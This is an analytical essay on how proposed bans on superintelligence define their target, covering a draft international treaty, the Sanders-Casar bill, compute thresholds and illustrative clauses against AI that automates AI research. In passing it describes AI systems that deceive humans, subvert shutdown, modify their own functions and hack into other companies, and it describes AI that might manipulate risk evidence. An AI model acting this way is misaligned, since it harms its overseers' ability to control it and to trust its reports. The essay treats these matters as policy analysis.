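The laws in force in Europe and several American states mostly require developers of large models to disclose information and take precautions. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have called for a ban on building superintelligence, so they have had to define it.

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". They meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That definition is clear enough for a petition, but a laboratory couldn't use it to decide when to stop, because it can compare a model with people only by testing the finished model.

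### The institute's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a ban on superintelligence could look like as an agreement between governments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, the drafters describe their numbers as best guesses and admit that they are not well versed in international law.

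Article II of the annotated draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with superhuman cognitive performance sufficient to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based directly on the harm rather than on a proxy for it. The book itself defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a system that excelled at virology, hacking and persuasion but was bad at poetry could meet the treaty's definition but not the book's.

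No inspector could apply this definition. A positive result on a full test would be the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and partial tests of hacking or virology would leave room to argue about whether those abilities together meet the definition.

The drafters therefore added a presumption clause. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without explicit permission from a new International Superintelligence Agency, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector has to show only that the training run exceeded the limits and that the developer had no permit.

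Article IV already bans the oversized run, but the clause also makes exceeding the numerical limit a breach of Article I, the promise not to seek superintelligence. That could affect how harshly other states respond. Under the European AI Act, a company can rebut the presumption that its model is highly capable. The institute's clause has no such provision, so a state that trained a large weather model without first getting an exemption would be accused of trying to build something that could kill everyone. Two-thirds of the agency's Executive Council can grant exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

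### The training limits

The table gives the limits in Article IV. The last column gives the calculated time 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need at full theoretical speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports it in advance, and the agency may monitor or pause it | 7 days to 2 years |
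| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than 73 days |

For a training run in the middle band, the state has to hand over the training code and an estimate of the number of operations, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

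The limit on further training is lower because such training adds a lot of ability for little computation. All training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect counts as further training, so the owner of a powerful model could not keep improving it at scale. However, Article IV sets the limit for each run and does not add successive runs together, so a developer could improve an old model through a series of runs just under 10²² without having to report any of them. The agency could argue that a planned series is one run, but the treaty should settle the point.

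The draft counts only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so in distillation it leaves out the computation a larger model uses to write the answers that a smaller model trains on. The result is probably much the same in California. The agency would still see the data for any run above 10²² and could ask where it came from.

The limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models exceed the ban threshold, and anyone could download them in 2025. The draft would let existing models stay in use but ban new ones of that size. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because they expected better methods to make a 10²⁴ model much stronger by the time a treaty took effect.

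They were right to expect that. By Epoch AI's central estimate of progress in training methods, a run of 10²⁴ operations a year after the draft would be about as effective as one of 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the time of drafting, which is not far short of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

### Sixteen chips, and the limits on research

The draft makes its training limits checkable by tracking AI chips. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It measures capacity by Total Processing Performance, the formula in American export rules, which puts the threshold at 253,440. That is about a forty-seventh of the threshold in the November 2026 American rule on renting chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find all its covered clusters and move them to declared facilities that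 the agency monitors.

The cluster rule complements the training limits. Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the ban line at full speed, and five years at 40 per cent of full speed, which a real run might achieve. A cluster small enough to stay undeclared could therefore hardly break the ban alone, though it could pass the reporting line in under three weeks.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they share work over a network, so a cluster need not be a working computer. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of three eight-chip servers in one building. This wording makes it harder to evade the rule by unplugging cables, and the draft separately forbids states from splitting up or rotating chips to evade it.

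The draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", and the word "primarily" is a weakness. Similar wording let governments argue about which landmines were anti-personnel. To close this gap, the draft also covers hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but that probably includes gaming graphics cards. About 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 cards match 16 H100s, so a computer shop with that many in stock could have a covered cluster.

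Limits on chips do not stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train models. At the same central rate, training that took 10²⁶ operations at the start takes 10²⁴ after about four and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI, in effect to keep the compute threshold from going out of date, and research that would undermine verification.

The research limits are also much harder to define than the numerical threshold. The draft's term "methods used to create frontier models" covers model architectures, training algorithms and data selection, but not methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This is a large omission, because Davidson and colleagues found that prompting and tools can greatly improve a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues would check the research limits through interviews and whistleblowers,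 which don't provide a measurement comparable to a chip count.

### Who may move the limits

Under the annotated draft, the agency's Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a simple majority, with no veto. By comparison, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add Novichok agents to a list.

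The institute's report proposes a different Council, which would begin with only the United States and China and could admit others later. The report argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change. With two members, however, each could presumably block the other.

A majority vote is faster, but an outvoted great power would probably leave, in this case over the treaty's central limit.

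The drafters offer their precedents only as background for particular articles. They model the agency partly on the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. For the training limits, they draw on the 1963 test ban, the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships that each navy had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty, which capped warheads at 6,000 a side. They acknowledge that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. These are good precedents for counting and inspecting, but they give little help with Article II because the negotiators were limiting things that already existed.

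### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

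The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban has two parts, and a system that meets either one qualifies. The wording changed in three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

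Dropping "match" made a practical difference. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI at about the human level. Under the first wording, Brockman's remark would have come close to admitting a violation. Under the second, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra was better than people at most things and specify which people. Astra may well beat an average adult at most written tasks, but beating the best specialist in each field is a far higher standard.

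The other part of the definition, which resembles the institute's, covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or "disempowerment" of humanity. The September summary's examples, overthrowing or "undermining" the American government, set a much lower threshold. A system that ran a successful propaganda campaign might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure used in the European AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department.

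### Any one of six traits

Another ban in the bill would affect far more systems. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them.

Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first dangerous ability listed in the Casar-Sanders bill, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and notes that the list includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they also named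 subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability.

"Could lead to" is a very loose test, since better reasoning or a longer memory could lead to superintelligence. The named traits are more definite, but most don't specify a degree. "Greatly" applies only to accelerating research, and Schlangen observes that a system that automates research falls under the ban without any need to measure the speed-up. Deception is an even looser criterion, since a chatbot deceives its opponent when it plays a game whose rules require bluffing.

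Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. His best evidence is that the sponsors, in their September press release, described today's models as able to hack into computers and to automate research that builds smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list. The ban on possession would then apply to the company that made such a model and, if the model was free to download, to anyone with a copy.

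A definition this wide is a bigger problem in a criminal statute than in a disclosure law. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

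Casar, who supports the bill, told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies only above 10²⁵ operations, but his answer does not address the objection about the traits, which have no such threshold.

A stronger answer is that the sponsors mean to cover some existing models. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies. It also quotes the three companies' earlier promises to stop development if their models outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as holding them to those promises. Two engineers, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, endorsed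 the bill in a personal capacity or in statements of support. Scholz called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

The department could also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which might let a developer keep its model. This would be difficult for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws is usually good at exploiting them. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had the same problem with intrusion software and needed four years to write exemptions for defenders.

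This evidence supports the objection to the bill's drafting, but not to its aim. If Congress wants to ban models that can hack or automate research, it can do so openly and specify how much ability is too much. The bill instead makes that decision in its definition of a "precursor", so the word "superintelligence" no longer limits what the bill bans.

The critics include people who want strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. The institute's own estimate supports his objection, since Scher and colleagues think that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill would direct the new department to seek an international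 ban with the State Department's help. Britain has a bill with the same aim, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Washington and Beijing

An international ban would need the two governments to mean the same thing by "superintelligence". At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He uses the word for all AI, while in the bill Sanders introduced the next day it means something nobody should build.

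Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week and again in Shenzhen in November. After the November meeting, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Requiring human control restricts how people use a system but doesn't specify which systems the guardrails cover. The vagueness probably made it easier to agree.

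### Three systems

The table applies the definitions to Astra, Pluribus (a program that beat professional poker players in 2019), and an imaginary general-purpose model trained efficiently with 5 × 10²³ operations. Training Astra almost certainly took far more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Definition | Astra | Pluribus | Small general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
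| Institute's definition | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Institute's training limits | Existing model stays lawful, but nobody could train another | No restriction | State must report the run |
| US definition of superintelligence | Arguable | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| US precursor traits | Covered | Covered if bluffing counts as deceiving humans | Covered if it shows one trait |
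| US pause | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Pluribus trained for eight days on a single server and can only play poker. A court would surely try to exclude it, but the quickest way would be to add a requirement of danger that the listed trait, as reported, does not contain. The narrow systems that ought to concern drafters are those that design viruses. The American bill covers them through its trait on weapons. The institute's draft applies the same limits to them as to any other model, without the lower threshold for biological data in President Biden's executive order. ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, is almost exactly at the draft's threshold for a ban.

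The numerical limits are least suited to the small general model, which the traits cover most easily. If better training methods gave it Astra's skill at hacking, it would still be a twentieth of the size at which the American pause begins, but the clause on precursor traits would cover it. That clause covers too much today, but it is also the part of the bill most likely to work once training takes much less compute. A redraft that simply replaced the traits with a compute figure would lose that advantage.

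### "No equivalent of naval tonnage"

Some sceptics doubt that any wording would help. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, was written a week before a meeting between Trump and Xi. It welcomes talks but opposes signing anything. It argues that the negotiators who limited navies in 1922 could at least count tons, while "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

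R Street cites two historical cases as warnings, arguing that in each, states that kept their word lost ground to one that didn't. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it.

Tonnage was a poor measure of fighting power, and limiting it did not stop several navies from cheating, but it was useful because an observer could estimate it from outside. AI chips are somewhat similar. Scher and colleagues stress that they are expensive and specialised, that a few companies make them, and that frontier training needs thousands. Neither they nor the American sponsors propose to count parameters. H100-equivalents are probably about as close as AI will come to a measure like tonnage.

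The Soviet example also shows less than R Street suggests, because the convention had no inspectors, while the institute's draft provides for inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

R Street has the stronger argument on research, however. Biopreparat passed as a civilian drug developer for years, and a few dozen people improving training algorithms would be easier to hide than a factory. The institute partly concedes this. It thought the agreement would work technically if states adopted it in late 2025, but that advances in AI methods could weaken it. It also lists drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, the exposure of secrets to inspectors and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore be easy to check but would go out of date. Limiting research as well would make the treaty last longer, but checking compliance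 would depend on informers.

### When the limits could end

The proposals differ most on what would lift them. The American pause would end when the department had its staff and rules, which is easy to verify, but Congress could meet that condition without anyone knowing how to control the systems. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The 2025 statement requires scientific consensus, which is closer to its signatories' concerns, but it does not specify who would decide when scientists agree. Scher and colleagues would halt development until it can proceed safely, which they think might take decades.

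Finke wants an organisation to write the conditions for lifting a cap by a set deadline. The institute's draft already includes such an organisation, an agency that may move the limits at any time, but it never requires the agency to state what would justify raising them. Adding a deadline would be a small change, and it would give governments that doubt the danger a reason to sign. The conditions would be as hard to write as Article II, because "safe" needs a test just as "superintelligence" does.

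Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal protects the other parties only if the departing state has to build a data centre before it can start training. Under the institute's draft, the chips stay in declared facilities, running existing models, so a state that left could start training on them the day its notice expired.

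## A ban on AI that automates AI research, drafted six ways

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but one trait that the Sanders-Casar bill lists as a precursor already partly exists. AI systems do some AI research and speed up more of it, while people still direct most of the work. Anyone drafting a ban on this capability today would have evidence to work from, much as the negotiators who banned blinding lasers in 1995 had prototypes. They would also have to distinguish the banned capability from the everyday use of AI tools.

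### What a drafter would know

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does. In its October 2026 securities filing, it reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The 26 per cent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

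A model can write most of a company's code without speeding up progress, because researchers may still be waiting for experiments to finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks looking for a change in the pace of progress. Its team reviewed training compute, staffing data, staff surveys, and results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

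In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Lorica, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

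Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company withheld a majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This included forecasts for future models and an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the company down. Even the published finding depends on private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. A treaty inspector would meet the same difficulty, because rivals may be able to use the data that prove an acceleration to speed up their own research.

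### How companies define the threshold

AI companies have already had to define this capability in their voluntary frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold, one based on what the models can do and one on the speed of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 have similar pairs of criteria.

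| Company | What AI can do | Speed of progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Double, observed or expected, and plausibly due in large part to automation | The rate it would expect, and the fastest it sustained, without much help from AI |
| OpenAI | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 |
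| Google DeepMind | Replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster, for example double | 2020 to 2024 |

A laboratory whose progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's speed tests but would fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as an assistant would.

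Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024 and had rewritten it four times by July 2026. In March 2025 it separated automating entry-level research from dramatically speeding up progress. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the rate of progress.

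The two readings differ widely. In an example in Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour that would take. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour (3 squared). She guesses that the figure for Anthropic today is about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and notes that staff put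 their own speed-up at about twelve. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20 per cent. A treaty that banned AI for "doubling researchers' productivity" would therefore apply much earlier than one that banned it for "doubling progress".

In July Anthropic considered another hard case, in which AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend might continue. It admitted in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

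On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He also gives the best reason for counting expectations, which is that the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show it.

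### Six illustrative clauses

Five cases test the clauses.

- Code-writing laboratory: models write most of its code, but people choose the research and progress has kept its old pace.
- Accelerated laboratory: AI has doubled the pace of progress, and staff supervise the work.
- Small team: twelve people rent 100 H100 chips, on which AI agents search day and night for cheaper ways to train models.
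- University project: agents plan and run small machine-learning experiments on a few chips, so that scholars can study how well automated science works.
- Secret state programme: it does what the accelerated laboratory does, at a site that the government does not acknowledge.

A sensible ban would cover the accelerated laboratory and the secret programme. It would also cover the small team, since cheaper training weakens every limit based on compute. It would not cover the code-writing laboratory or the university.

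The clauses below are illustrations written for this reference, and no government has proposed them.

- Purpose: "No party shall develop, possess or use AI systems for AI research, of types or on a scale that have no justification for safety testing, for education, or for other purposes that do not include making general-purpose AI more capable."
- Design: "No party shall develop or use AI systems specifically designed, as their sole function or as one of their functions, to carry out AI research without human direction."
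- Effect: "No party shall permit a developer to use AI in AI research if that use has doubled, or will probably double, the pace at which its models improve, compared with the fastest pace that leading developers sustained before 2025."
- Number: "No party shall permit any organisation to run AI systems on AI research using chips with a combined Total Processing Performance above 12,000,000."
- List: "No party shall permit an AI system to do either of the following unless a person approves each step: (a) choose, design and run experiments on AI models; or (b) change how another AI model is trained. The parties shall review this list every year."
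- Consultation: "A party that believes that AI able to carry out AI research with little human direction is emerging may call a meeting, at which the parties shall discuss limits. Until they agree, and for no more than 180 days, no party shall permit the use of such AI to develop other AI."

The table shows which cases each clause covers, and how each clause does on checking and durability.

| | Should it be covered? | Purpose | Design | Effect | Number | List | Consultation |
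|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing laboratory | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, if staff review the code | No |
| Accelerated laboratory | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable | For 180 days, if a party asks |
| Small team | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| University project | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Secret state programme | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Unlikely |
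| Can others check it? | | Poorly | Partly | Only with private data | Partly | From logs | Poorly |
| Does it last three years? | | Yes | Poorly | Poorly | No | With yearly review | Yes |

### The surprising results

The design clause covers the university project, the least dangerous of the five, but may miss the accelerated laboratory. The scholars wrote their software specifically to run experiments on its own, as its code shows. The laboratory uses a general-purpose model that its customers also use to draft contracts, so it can argue that nobody designed the model for research. Training records might disprove this if the company had trained the model on research tasks. But as general models improve, they may need less special training to do research, and the records would then contain little evidence.

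The purpose clause has to permit only a narrow list of purposes, so it covers the code-writing laboratory. A general exemption for "peaceful purposes", like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, would exempt any company that wants better products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, the core of the company's business plan. An exemption for commerce would therefore exempt the main target. The narrower wording still leaves a loophole for safety testing, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

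On paper, the effect clause makes only one mistake, which is to miss the small team that sells training methods and has no series of models whose progress anyone could measure. Its weakness is that the effect is hard to prove, as a dispute over Anthropic's models of July 2026 shows. In its public risk report that August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

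These people were well informed and had access to the same data. Crossing the threshold would only have triggered security projects, monitoring and outside review, whereas a ban would have required the company to stop. A developer facing a ban has a strong incentive to report 1.97 as "less than two", and an equally strong one to keep its expectations modest.

The baseline also gets harder to establish. METR has measured the effect of AI on programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that its sample was missing the tasks developers expected AI to help with most, and that this problem would grow. Staff surveys are not an adequate substitute. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's previous risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. By 2029, the pace of 2024 will be a poor guide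 to how fast a laboratory would have moved without AI.

The numerical clause cannot separate the code-writing laboratory from the accelerated one, because both use far more than the permitted 760 or so H100s for research. The figure comes from the American rule on renting chips. Inspectors could count the chips but would struggle to tell what they were used for, because a research agent is a finished model working through a task, and the chips that run it look much like chips that serve customers.

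The figure would also go out of date quickly. If the computation needed to run research agents halves every eight months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for training, then after three years about 34 chips could do the work of 760. The small team's 100 chips could do work that takes more than 2,200 today. Research automation could speed this up by producing more efficient methods.

Under the list, the accelerated laboratory's best defence is that its staff are in charge. Anthropic describes the research that Claude leads as supervised by people, and a person who approves hundreds of steps an hour would satisfy the wording while directing very little. The word "or" in the clause brings in the university, whose agents run experiments but do not change how anyone trains a model. If the word were "and", the university would be exempt, but a laboratory could avoid the ban by having a person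 approve either the experiments or the changes to training.

The list has one practical advantage, which is that inspectors could read developers' logs. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. But the policy also warns that at this level of capability, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence.

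The consultation clause lasts well mainly because it defines so little. Since the capability already partly exists, a party could call the first meeting on the day the treaty took effect, and a party that was ahead could wait out the 180 days. The clause also depends on governments learning that something has changed. Anthropic has written that it saw its thresholds as possible occasions for urging other companies and governments to act. Yet Zinner found no separate announcement, in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, of its November decision that it had met this threshold.

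### The best combination

The treaty works best if it uses the number, the list and the effect for different purposes. The number is a chip limit, and any organisation that runs AI on AI research above it must declare the work, keep logs and accept inspections. The list sets out what the organisation may not do above that limit. The effect determines who has the burden of proof. If a developer's models improve at 1.5 times the old pace or more, inspectors presume that human approval has become a formality, and the developer must show otherwise or stop. A presumption can use a lower figure than a ban because the developer gets a chance to answer. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to support a sharp line at two.

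The code-writing laboratory could then continue its work if it kept logs. The accelerated laboratory would face the presumption, and its staff would have to show that they direct the research. The university would fall below the chip limit. The same rules would apply to the secret programme, but inspectors would first have to find its chips.

Inspectors would need better access than the public has now. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reports under the company's policy still largely rely on self-reporting. METR's visit shows that a company can open its data to outsiders and let them publish a conclusion without the evidence. Treaty inspectors could do the same, telling governments only whether a laboratory had crossed the line. Other governments would have to trust the inspectors, which would be difficult for Washington and Beijing if a finding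 went against either of them.

The combination's weakest point is that it misses the small team completely. This matters less today, because a team that finds a cheaper way to train a model may still lack the chips to train a large one. In three years, on the estimate above, the team could do as much automated research as an organisation well over the limit can do now. The parties could lower the limit each year to keep up, but it would soon cover the university too, which runs similar software on similar machines and differs mainly in what it means to do with the results.
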